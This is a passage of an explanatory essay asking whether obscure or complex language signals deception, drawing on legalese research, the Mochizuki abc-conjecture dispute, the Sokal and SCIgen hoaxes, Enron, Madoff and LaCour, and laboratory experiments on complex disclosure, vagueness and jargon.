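One correct number doesn't prove a whole theory. Einstein had also accounted for a small oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859, but he knew the answer he needed before he started. The eclipse was better evidence for an outsider because Einstein had published his prediction first and other people did the measuring. Those people weren't neutral, since Eddington already admired the theory, but he had to publish his measurements, which protected outsiders from his enthusiasm.

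### Contracts and laws

Contracts seem to be hard for a different reason. The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson compared them with nine other kinds of written and spoken English in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). Contracts contained far more rare words, passive verbs, words in capitals and clauses placed in the middle of other clauses.

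A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another one, so readers have to remember how the outer clause began while they work through the inner one. Here is an invented example:

- The tenant, if the landlord, having inspected the flat, finds damage, shall pay for repairs.
- The landlord may inspect the flat. If he finds damage, the tenant must pay for repairs.

Neither version contains a legal concept that a tenant wouldn't know. The first is harder only because of the order of its parts.

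In two experiments, 184 people read contract excerpts with or without these difficult features. Even experienced readers remembered and understood less when the features were present. Centre-embedding reduced recall more than the other features did. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson concluded that contracts are hard mainly because they overload the reader's memory, rather than because the reader has never studied law.

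In *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), the same researchers concluded that lawyers write densely out of convenience and tradition. It is easy to start from an old contract that worked. The study also tested other explanations, including the curse of knowledge and the idea that dense writing keeps clients dependent on lawyers. Lawyers remembered and understood dense contracts less well than plain ones, just as laypeople do. This counts against the curse of knowledge, which would require lawyers to find their own style easy. They also judged the plain contracts to be equally enforceable, better written and more likely to get a client's signature.

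Copying can't fully explain convoluted legal language, though. In *Even laypeople use legalese* (2024), people without legal training wrote laws against crimes such as burglary and drunk driving. Even without a template, they put clauses inside clauses. They did so much less when they wrote a story about the same crime or explained the law to a visitor from abroad. Those who edited an existing law wrote no more convolutedly than those who started from scratch, which is evidence against the copying explanation.

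The researchers call their explanation the magic spell hypothesis. A spell has to sound unusual to signal that its words are supposed to do something. People seem to expect the same of laws, which change what is permitted as soon as they come into force.

These volunteers had no clients to keep and nothing to hide, yet they wrote like lawyers when asked to write a law. A tenant therefore learns almost nothing about a landlord's honesty from an unreadable lease. The experiments don't rule out abuse of the convention. A company can easily hide an unfair fee in dense language because its contract looks like everyone else's.

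### The abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, released four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture, one of the most important open problems in number theory. More than fourteen years later, mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof is correct.

The conjecture itself is fairly easy to state. Take positive whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c, and multiply together all the different primes that divide any of them. Call the product d. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, which is much bigger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture says that cases like the second one are rare. In the form given by O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, only finitely many of these triples satisfy

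c > d^(1 + ε)

for any fixed ε above zero, however small.

The proof is hard to follow. Mochizuki based it on a theory of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Project LANA (2026), an international group of mathematicians examining the theory, attributes the difficulty to the length of the papers, their reliance on his many earlier works, and the number of terms he invented. Readers have to learn about "Hodge theaters", "log-shells" and "prime strips" before they can start looking for a mistake. By Larson's standard, a text is obscure if it uses terms that specialists don't share, so this writing was obscure and not merely jargon, although Mochizuki did define his terms.

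Three months after the papers appeared, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and blogger, objected to the headlines. She argued that people who claim a proof have to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves, and that until then it isn't a proof. An argument can be correct even if nobody has read it, but other mathematicians couldn't build on this one, so for practical purposes she was right.

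The dispute became much more specific in March 2018, when two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then published an objection to a single step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which Mochizuki uses to derive the inequality that leads to the abc conjecture.

Very roughly, the step requires comparing sizes that he has measured on different copies of the number line. Scholze and Stix drew a loop of conversions between these copies. One side of the loop multiplies a size by the average of the squares 1², 2², 3² and so on, up to a limit that depends on the set-up, while the other side leaves it unchanged. With a limit of 3, the average is (1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.7. This is like changing dollars into euros, then yen, then back into dollars, and ending up with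 4.7 times as much money, so at least one of the exchange rates must be wrong. A correction would make the loop consistent, but it would also make the final inequality too weak to prove abc. Scholze and Stix thought no small change could save the argument.

Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating objects that he deliberately keeps separate as if they were identical. In his view, the contradiction was only in their version. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he called his critics the "redundant copies school" because they believe his separate copies are unnecessary.

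Peer review didn't help outsiders much. The journal PRIMS accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but Mochizuki's institute edits PRIMS, and he was its chief editor (he took no part in handling the papers). The critics said the published version had the same gap. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) takes a third position, agreeing that something is missing from Mochizuki's text but saying that his own theory supplies it. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in IUT.

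A computer check could settle the matter without anyone having to trust either side. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a program such as Lean does the checking, so the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or the reader's patience. But somebody first has to write the proof in a formal language, without leaving anything out.

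Project LANA is trying to do this for the disputed step. Its members include Hoshi, who knows the theory from working on it, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led a similar project to check a difficult theorem of Scholze's. Scholze himself issued that challenge in December 2020, and according to the ZEN Mathematics Center, the team finished in July 2022. Fumiharu Kato, who leads LANA, says the earlier project gave him the idea.

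LANA's interim report of July 2026 gives no verdict on IUT. It reduces the dispute to whether two constructions, one direct and one through Mochizuki's elaborate reconstruction, give the same result for at least one permitted choice along the way. LANA believes that abc would follow if somebody proved that they do, but says it has no proof. It agrees with Scholze and Stix that their loop is inconsistent, but doesn't think Mochizuki's argument has to pass through that loop.

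Trying to write the argument for a computer also exposed some empty wording. Mochizuki relies on the output of one procedure being "linked" to its input, meaning that the two have the same structure. LANA points out that all objects of this type have the same structure, so any two are linked, and the word needs a more precise definition. This is like arguing that two people must be close relatives because they have a common ancestor. Mochizuki may well mean something stronger, but readers had argued about these papers for years without agreeing on what it was.

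In *Various and Sundry* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit concluded from the report that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, and that PRIMS had therefore published an incomplete proof. A commenter objected that LANA locates the problem differently. Woit called his view a non-expert opinion and said the experts he used to consult had told him the subject was a waste of time.

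Mochizuki has also taken up Lean. He discussed it in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), and *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) includes skeletal code for the disputed step. He presents Lean there as a way to communicate as well as to verify. LANA welcomed the code his group had shared, but said many parts of it still had to be filled in.

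On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture by another route, working closely with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three weeks earlier, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. This time he first released only the statements of his results. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) counts 41 Lean files, each with a placeholder where the proof will go.

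A number theorist could therefore see on the first day exactly what Alpöge was asserting, but not yet why it was true. Mochizuki's full text has been public since 2012, but it is hard to say what one step asserts. A separate proof of the abc conjecture doesn't repair that step, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

None of this requires suspecting Mochizuki of fraud. He has published everything, answered questions for years and started to write his argument in a form that a computer could reject. A person who knew the proof was empty wouldn't behave this way. His claim remains unestablished because nobody has yet produced the missing step in a form that others can check.

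### Nonsense that editors accepted

Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, deliberately wrote a nonsensical paper, *Transgressing the Boundaries: Towards a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity*, which the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published in 1996. It argued, with over a hundred footnotes, that physical reality is fundamentally a social and linguistic construct and that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. Sokal then announced in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that the paper was a parody, written to test whether a leading journal in the field would print nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' political views.

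The editors, Bruce Robbins and Andrew Ross, replied that the article had struck them as "a little hokey" from the start. They had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, and he had refused. They eventually published it in a special issue about disputes over science because they took it for a working physicist's sincere attempt to engage with their field. *Social Text* didn't send articles to outside referees at the time. The editors also thought, rightly, that Sokal had abused their trust.

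Their reply makes them look more careless about the content than gullible about the style. By their own account, the prose didn't impress them, and they printed the article because of who had written it. This is close to what Sperber's guru effect would predict, except that they hardly claimed to find the article deep. They could also easily have asked a physicist about it. Some of its worst claims are quite easy to understand, such as the suggestion that the value of π depends on history.

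Sokal's hoax tested one journal and had no control. He didn't send it a clear article with the same politics, or an equally dense one by an unknown author with the opposite politics, so we can't tell how much the obscurity helped the article get published. Sokal later wrote that publication alone proved very little about cultural studies as a whole. The hoax did show that the journal's editors had printed an article about physics that they couldn't judge, without asking anyone who could.

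In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles nonsensical computer-science papers at random, complete with graphs and references. A conference in Florida accepted one of them. The organisers said they had accepted it without a review because their reviewers had not replied by the deadline. They withdrew the acceptance once the hoax became public.

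The problem extended beyond one conference. In 2014 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé reported finding more than 120 SCIgen papers in conference proceedings from two major publishers, Springer and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Both publishers removed the papers. Springer later worked with Labbé's university on a program to detect such papers before publication.

These papers were probably published because hardly anyone read them, not because experts in computer science can't tell their own jargon from gibberish. A specialist who read a page of one would notice that consecutive sentences have nothing to do with each other. The system that was supposed to put that page in front of a specialist failed, and an outsider who trusts a paper because it was published is relying on the same system.

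These papers are also rare. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021), by Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé, describes a much wider search that found 243 of them. They estimated a rate of about 75 per million papers in computing, or one in 13,000. Their method could find only papers from SCIgen and similar programs, so the rate for all kinds of nonsense would be higher. Even so, someone who can't follow a computer-science paper should consider almost every other explanation before concluding that it is nonsense.

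### Enron's footnotes

Enron, an American energy company, is probably the best example of obscure language hiding a fraud. It traded with partnerships run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and used these deals to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. The company had to mention the deals in its filings. Its annual report for 2000 does so in a footnote about partnerships "whose general partner's managing member is a senior officer of Enron", which means that one of Enron's own executives was on the other side of the deals.

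After the company collapsed, a committee of its board investigated. The Powers report of February 2002, named after the committee's chairman, William Powers, called the disclosures "obtuse" and said they failed to convey what was really going on. It attributed this partly to an effort to avoid revealing how much Fastow stood to gain. He had made at least $30 million. The report also found that deals with the partnerships had helped Enron overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. This was obfuscation in the strict sense, because Enron's people could have written a clearer footnote and had a reason not to.

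Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on share prices falling, began studying Enron in the autumn of 2000 after reading a newspaper article about energy companies that immediately booked the expected profits of long-term contracts. He later told Congress that he and his colleagues read the footnotes in Enron's financial statements over and over and couldn't work out how the deals described in them affected the company's finances.

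They did learn two things from the filings. First, Enron had set up businesses, apparently to trade with itself, and one of its executives ran them. That was strange whatever the details were, and the footnote did disclose it, though not clearly. Second, Enron earned only about 7% a year before tax on the money invested in it, while Chanos estimated that this money cost the company about 9%. By his estimate, Enron was losing about $2 a year on every $100 of capital, so a company widely admired for its profits was not really making any.

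Chanos started betting against Enron in November 2000, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. In between, others asked plain questions and got poor answers. On a call with investors in April 2001, the fund manager Richard Grubman complained that Enron was the only financial company that couldn't produce a balance sheet along with its earnings. Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, insulted him in reply.

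Hindsight can make Enron's obscure disclosures look like stronger evidence of fraud than they were. Plenty of honest companies publish footnotes that nobody can follow, and investors who lose money betting against them get less attention than those who were right about Enron. Most of the analysts who covered Enron still recommended its shares in October 2001. The obscurity seems to have worked as intended, since even Chanos never deciphered the deals. He didn't need to, because he could see the conflict of interest and the low return without understanding them.

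### Madoff and the canvassing study

Bernard Madoff gave his investors an account that was easy to follow. He reported returns of roughly 1% a month for years, in good markets and bad. His stated method had a technical name, "split-strike conversion", but he could explain it in a few sentences. He would buy shares in large American companies, buy options that limited his losses if prices fell, and pay for those options by selling others that gave away some of the gains if prices rose. Honest investors use this method, but Madoff didn't carry out the trades. By the end, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist.

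Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, worked this out long before. His employer had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns, and he couldn't. In 2005 he sent the SEC a document called *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*. In it he pointed out that Madoff had lost money in only seven months out of fourteen and a half years, and never more than 0.55%. American shares fall in more than a third of all months. Options can limit the losses, but they cost money, so a fund using this method should have had many small losses. Markopolos also calculated that there weren't enough options of the right kind to protect as much money as Madoff was managing.

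Nobody independent could confirm that the trades had happened. A fund normally has a separate company hold its investments, but Madoff's own firm made the trades, kept the assets and wrote the statements. His auditor was a suburban New York practice with one active accountant. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never checked his trading with an independent third party. The fraud ended only in December 2008, when clients asked for about $7 billion during the financial crisis and he couldn't pay.

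In this case, the fraud was easier to follow than the warning, so an official who judged by clarity would have trusted Madoff over Markopolos. Markopolos's document is full of option pricing, and he told Congress that the SEC's staff didn't have the training to understand it. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, had a simple story.

Some scientific frauds have also been easy to follow. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a well-known political scientist. It reported that a single doorstep conversation of about twenty minutes with a gay canvasser made voters more favourable to same-sex marriage for months. Newspapers and radio programmes easily explained this to the public. But LaCour had invented the survey data, and Green had never seen the original data.

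David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, also graduate students, found the problem because they admired the study and wanted to do something similar. Far fewer people agreed to take part in their survey than LaCour had reported for his. They phoned the survey company he said he had used, which had no knowledge of the project and no record of the employee he said he had dealt with.

They then examined the data with the statistician Peter Aronow. LaCour had supposedly recruited voters around Los Angeles and asked them to rate their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. Their first ratings had almost exactly the same distribution as those in an existing national survey, which was very unlikely for a different group of people. The later ratings looked like the first ones with a little random noise added, and lacked the odd jumps that real people produce when they answer the same question twice.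 Broockman, Kalla and Aronow published their findings in May 2015. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal retracted it within days. LaCour said he had deleted the raw data to protect the participants.

Nothing in the wording revealed the fraud, and the claim was reasonable. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia*, in which canvassers talked to voters in Miami for about ten minutes. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

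## Experiments in which speakers choose how clear to be

Enron's footnotes are unusual because investigators later worked out what a clear version would have disclosed. With most obscure texts, outsiders don't know how plain an honest version could have been or what the writer wanted readers to believe. Economists avoid this problem by having people play a game in a laboratory. The experimenters choose the facts and decide what earns money, so they know the truth and each player's motive. They can also count exactly how much needless complexity a player has added.

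### A game with a secret number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, ran the game most directly relevant to the popular rule. They recruited 294 people, all aged 25 or younger, to play 30 rounds each at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In every round, a computer paired the players at random and made one the sender and one the receiver. It then showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely.

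The sender had to report the secret number truthfully but could choose to give it as a single number or as a sum of up to 20 numbers. For a sum, the computer picked random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number without paper or a calculator. If she ran out of time, the computer guessed at random for her.

Senders earned more when receivers guessed higher, and receivers earned more when their guess was closer to the secret number. Both sides knew this, and after each round both learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. By the unraveling argument, receivers should assume that anyone who sends a long report has the lowest number, so only a sender with a 1 should send one. But only 43% of reports had five figures or fewer.

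| Secret number | Senders who used 15–20 figures | Senders who used 1–5 figures | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

In the full set of results, senders used 15 figures or more for 59% of the numbers from 1 to 5 and for 16% of those from 6 to 10, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.6. A long report therefore raised the chance that the number was in the lower half from 50% to 78%. The likelihood ratio is much higher than the 1.5 or so that the obfuscation index achieves on scientific papers, but still well short of 10, even though every receiver knew that the sender wanted a high guess and could have given a single plain figure. Nobody in this game could lie, so complexity was a sign only of bad news.

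The pattern grew stronger with practice. The average report of a 10 shrank from 5.8 figures in the first ten rounds to 2.5 in the last ten, while the average report of a 1 grew from 14.5 to 16. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, senders could withhold bad news but couldn't complicate it, and repeated feedback moved players towards full disclosure. When senders could complicate their reports, they continued to do so despite repeated feedback.

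### One round, step by step

Suppose the secret number is 3. If the sender reports it as one figure and the receiver guesses 3, the receiver earns 110 points and the sender loses 6 (150 points were worth a dollar). So the sender asks for 20 figures, and the receiver sees something like this:

7, −4, 9, −10, 3, 6, −8, 2, −5, 10, −1, 4, −9, 7, −6, 5, −2, −8, 3, 0

The figures add up to 3, but a receiver who misreads the −2 as 2 will get 7. If she guesses 7, the sender earns 75 points and she earns 57. If she had guessed 3, the sender would have earned 81 points fewer and she would have earned 53 more.

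She could have protected herself by considering how rarely a sender with a 7 would send such a long report. In the experiment, only 5% of the reports with 15 figures or more came from senders with a 7, and 56% came from senders with a 3 or less. Suppose she adds up half of these long reports correctly, and her wrong totals are equally likely to be off by any whole number from 1 to 9 in either direction. Out of 1,000 long reports, 50 will come from senders with a 7, and she will add up 25 of those correctly. She will get 475 of the other 950 wrong, and about 26 of those wrong totals will be 7.

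When her total is 7, she is right slightly less than half the time, and when she is wrong the true number is usually lower, so her best guess is 6. If she believes she never makes mistakes, she will guess 7, no matter how well she understands why senders write long reports.

This example is more dramatic than most rounds. When senders used a long report for a 3, receivers who answered in time guessed about 3.4 on average.

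### Why complexity paid

Long reports benefited senders because receivers' guesses were too high on average. When a report had 20 figures, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess 4.1. About a quarter of this gap came from the time limit. Receivers ran out of time on almost 10% of these reports, and the computer then guessed at random, averaging about 5.5, which helped senders with low numbers. Another part of the gap was unavoidable, because when the secret number was 1, the lowest possible, any wrong guess was too high.

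Receivers were too suspicious of long reports in general, even though they were too trusting of the individual ones they added up. When reports had 16 to 20 figures, the secret number averaged 3.6, and receivers' guesses during the game averaged 4.2. After the last round, the experimenters asked them what the average had been for reports of that length, and their answers averaged 2.5.

In the 2018 working paper, Jin and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence. They gave 160 of the players a test of four sums, each with 20 numbers. About 64% got at least three right, while 73% thought they had. But the players' average prediction of other people's scores was exactly right. A receiver who trusts her own total sees little reason to lower her guess, even if she knows that long reports usually mean low numbers.

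Jin and colleagues changed the emphasis in the version they published in 2022. They say in its abstract that the mistakes could come from either overconfidence or naivety about why senders use complexity. They had relied mainly on average beliefs in the working paper, and those weren't naive. In a 2021 revision, they looked at individuals and classed 12.6% as naive, because these players overestimated the numbers that had come with long reports. By comparison, 33.8% of those who took the test overestimated their own score.

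The revision also compares the two explanations using a mathematical model of how receivers guess. If receivers have accurate beliefs and make ordinary arithmetic mistakes, the model predicts that they will guess about 0.18 too low when a long report contains a middling number, from 4 to 7. They actually guessed about 0.10 too high. Assuming that 12.6% of receivers are naive only changes the prediction to 0.15 too low. Adding as much overconfidence as was measured in the test changes it to 0.02 too high, which is much closer to the actual result.

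This favours overconfidence, but not decisively. The experimenters asked about beliefs only at the end and didn't pay for accurate answers, so more players may have been naive during the game than their answers suggest. In the 2018 analysis, players who overrated themselves on the test didn't make significantly larger mistakes in the game. The 2021 analysis, which looked at whether guesses were too high, found links with both overconfidence and naivety. The cautious wording of the published abstract therefore seems right.

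If overconfidence is the main cause, warning people about complexity may not help much. Seventy players did more sums after learning how often each answer would come up. Low answers were as common as they had been in long reports. When the answer was 1, players still overestimated it by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. With so few players, the difference could easily be due to chance.

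The 2018 paper also reports that receivers who guessed quickly on long reports tended to follow their general beliefs about complexity, while those who took longer made larger mistakes. Harder sums take longer, so the extra time may not have caused the mistakes. But it is plausible that people who work hard to understand a difficult document become attached to their interpretation of it.

All of this concerns addition, and Jin and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence matters in the same way when the complexity is in the language. People find out fairly often that they have added something up wrongly, but a reader who has misunderstood a paragraph may never discover it, which could make overconfidence about language worse. But an unfamiliar word is easier to notice than a slip in a sum, so jargon may make readers less sure of themselves.

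### Vague statements that are true

A college in tenth place is likely to call itself a "top 10" college. The claim is true and easy to understand, but it can lead readers to imagine a higher rank. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) studied this kind of vagueness with 158 people in Munich, who each played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver.

Each sender had a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess high. Here too, senders could not lie. In one version of the game, they could name any range that included their number, or say nothing. In the other, they had to give the exact number or say nothing.

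Senders who could name a range behaved much as theory predicts. Those with a 3 most often said "3 to 5". Senders with a 2 soon learned to say "2 to 5", though those with a 1 more often kept quiet. A receiver who hears "2 to 5" and thinks about the sender's motive will guess 2, the bottom of the range, because a sender with a 3 or better would have started the range higher. A naive receiver will guess the middle, 3.5.

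The guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its exact middle. Deversi and colleagues classed the 57% of receivers who hardly ever chose the middle as sophisticated, and the rest as naive. The naive receivers' mistake was different from overconfidence about sums, because they understood what "2 to 5" meant but not why the sender had said it.

The drawback of requiring precision was that senders with poor numbers stopped disclosing them. Senders disclosed something in 75% of rounds when they could be vague, and in about 52% when they had to be exact. Receivers also guessed too high when a sender in the precise version said nothing. Their average guess was about 1.7, while the true average was about 1.25.

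Naive receivers still guessed about a quarter of a point closer to the truth under the precise rule. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all receivers, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. It became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders had played as theory predicts. They reasoned that professional marketers would make fewer mistakes than volunteers. But they chose this restriction after seeing the data, so the benefit to naive receivers is the more reliable finding.

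Receivers also improved with practice. Their average guess fell from about a third of the way up the range at the start of the vague version to about a fifth in the last five rounds. However, they learned the secret number after every round, and someone reading a college brochure seldom gets such feedback.

### Vagueness in place of a lie

In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) tested what people do when they are free to lie, which neither game shows. Each of 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis saw a random number from 1 to 10 and then reported a number, and the experimenters paid 50 cents times the number reported. In one task, students had to report a single number. In the other, they could tick as many numbers as they liked, and the computer picked one of those at random to decide their pay.

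A student who sees a 3 earns $1.50 by reporting it honestly and $5 by claiming a 10. If she ticks both 3 and 10, she still includes the true number and earns $3.25 on average. Ticking 3, 8, 9 and 10 raises her average to $3.75.

Most students were vague when they could be. In the anonymous sessions, this option led fewer students to lie outright, but the average reported number was higher. Being vague gave them part of the profit of a lie without the guilt. When the experimenter knew who they were, students were vague more often but less blatantly. Vague students in the anonymous sessions mostly ticked only the true number and 10, but far fewer identifiable students did this.

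The comparison between anonymous and identifiable students is slightly unreliable because students chose their own time slots and the experimenters ran the larger sessions anonymously. The reports also had no receivers, and some people may feel worse about misleading a person than about overcharging a research budget. But in the experiment in *Deceptive Communication* (2021), which did have receivers, senders also preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth.

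These results complicate the popular rule, because a vague speaker may well have something to hide but be vague out of reluctance to lie, while a less scrupulous one can give a clear, false answer. A listener who rejects every vague answer could therefore be told more lies. Sun and Papadokonstantaki cite an experiment by Wood (2022) in which communication became more accurate when senders could choose between precise and vague messages.

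### Managers writing up a bad year

In *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018) asked experienced managers to write about a company's results. This task is closer to what executives do when they write reports than having students pick numbers. The experimenters decided whether the results were good or bad, which they could not have done with real companies, and varied how strong a motive the managers had to present themselves favourably.

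Bad news came out less readable than good news only when that motive was stronger. The gap arose mainly because managers with good news tried to write clearly, rather than because those with bad news tried to be obscure. If real companies behave the same way, part of the link that Li found between poor earnings and hard-to-read annual reports may come from successful companies trying harder to write clearly. An ordinary dense report would then show only that its author had no good news to report.

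Asay and colleagues found that managers with bad results also tried to make them look better by writing more about the future, offering causes for the poor performance, and using more passive verbs and fewer personal pronouns. By contrast, the fraudulent companies that Moffitt and Burns studied used "we" and "our" more often than honest ones. This may be because managers explaining a real loss want to distance themselves from it, while those reporting a false profit are happy to take credit for it.

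### When the complexity may not be optional

In the secret-number game, complexity was informative because receivers knew that the sender could have avoided it. Outside the game, listeners rarely know this. Suppose the computer had forced half of all senders to use a long report, whatever their number, and the rest had behaved as they did in the experiment. Senders would then have used long reports for about 80% of the numbers from 1 to 5 and 58% of those from 6 to 10, and the likelihood ratio would have dropped from 3.6 to 1.4.

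Jin and colleagues describe a similar game by de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in which receivers had to count red and blue balls. The sender chose an easy or a hard display, but the choice took effect only some of the time. An honest sender could therefore end up with a hard display by bad luck, and other senders might exploit that excuse. Most senders obfuscated when it suited them, which was a sensible strategy in that game even against perfectly rational receivers.

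In the game, a 10 was also as easy to report as a 1, whereas Aghamolla and Smith found that good news in real companies' reports can be complicated. An investor who concluded from the game that complicated reports hide bad news would mistake some of the best companies for some of the worst.

Unlike the receivers, who had only the report, investors can consult other sources. A press release from the American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp on how investors respond to hard-to-read explanations of poor results. The researchers concluded that investors who read such explanations are likely to discount the managers' optimism or give more weight to outside sources. A manager who obscures a bad year may therefore lead investors to rely on clearer accounts from others.

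## Experiments on how listeners rate jargon and nonsense

Obscure language helps a deceiver only if listeners react to it the way the deceiver wants. In the secret-number game, every receiver knew that the sender wanted a high guess. People who read a health article or watch a business presentation seldom get such a clear warning, and they may mistake unfamiliar words for knowledge. To test this, psychologists ask people to rate the same message in different wording, or the same nonsense from different speakers.

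### Jargon in an empty explanation

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. They began with circular explanations, which only restate the thing to be explained. The circular explanation for why some candy gives off light when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added the jargon phrases "charged leptons collide" and "in the form of electromagnetic waves". A third replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

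The jargon contributes very little. Electrons are charged leptons, and all visible light consists of electromagnetic waves, whether or not it comes from candy.

Other participants read complete explanations. In the one about candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, whose discharges release energy that can re-emerge as visible light. A further group read "minimal" explanations, which gave only part of the mechanism. All of them rated how satisfying each explanation was, from 1 to 7. (The averages for the versions with jargon follow from the published differences.)

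| Explanation | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised its rating by 0.68 points. In a complete explanation, adding jargon made no detectable difference, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered the rating by 0.39. Readers still rated even the most jargon-heavy complete explanations (4.01) above circular ones with added jargon (3.49), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Jargon made this harder, narrowing the gap between complete and circular explanations from 1.59 points to about 0.8, whether it was added or substituted.

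These averages come from separate experiments with different people. Cruz and Lombrozo later tested both circular and complete explanations in one experiment with 1,014 people and found the same pattern. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but did not raise it for complete ones.

When jargon replaced the plain words of a circular explanation, readers rated the explanation 0.48 points less comprehensible but 0.40 points more satisfying. In complete explanations, readers rated text with either kind of jargon as less comprehensible and no more satisfying.

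This gives the popular rule some support. Replacing plain words with jargon makes a good explanation slightly less satisfying to laypeople but makes an empty one more satisfying. If speakers wanted only to satisfy laypeople and knew how laypeople react, jargon would be more common in empty explanations than in good ones. But experts mostly write for each other, and many have forgotten which of their words outsiders don't know.

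### Why the jargon works

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that jargon fills it. One of their topics was a claimed link between scented candles and bladder cancer. A reader who is told that burning candles changes "base excision repair" (one of the ways cells mend damaged DNA) doesn't know what the term means, but she assumes that it connects candles to cancer and that someone who knew the term would see how.

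Researchers asked people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Readers saw fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon than in those without it. This effect was weaker for complete explanations.

Cruz and Lombrozo also tested invented jargon. One circular explanation said that food waste in landfills goes through chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases, and the version with jargon named "hydrolysis" as one of these transformations. In another experiment, they replaced the real terms with made-up ones such as "dryholysis". Readers again found the explanation more satisfying with the extra terms than without them, so they can't have been relying on half-remembered chemistry.

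The researchers then put invented jargon in mock social media posts. Each of the 1,012 participants saw a version with or without jargon, and nobody had to say how much jargon it contained. Jargon lowered the gap rating by 0.44 points, and each point lower on that scale went with 0.65 points more satisfaction. Multiplying these gives 0.29 points, which accounts for the whole effect of jargon on satisfaction and is less than half the size of the effect in the first experiment. Perhaps invented terms impress people less than real ones, or people react more strongly to jargon when they can compare explanations with and without it.

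The appearance of expertise can't fully explain why jargon made incomplete explanations more satisfying. Readers credited writers who used jargon with more expertise even when the explanation was complete, but jargon didn't make complete explanations any more satisfying. It would have if people were simply satisfied with whatever experts told them.

The statistics on gaps are less convincing than they look. In the experiment with both kinds of explanation, participants answered the question about gaps just before the one about satisfaction, on the same page. Someone might have answered "few gaps" and "very satisfying" only because they were vaguely impressed.

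Accepting jargon one doesn't understand isn't necessarily foolish, because much of what anyone knows about science is that other people understand it. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, a study of how a "community of knowledge" affects trust, people believed a scientific finding more, and rated their own understanding of it higher, after learning that experts understood it. The effect was stronger when the news came from a local newspaper than from an academic journal, perhaps because people already assume that experts are involved in a journal.

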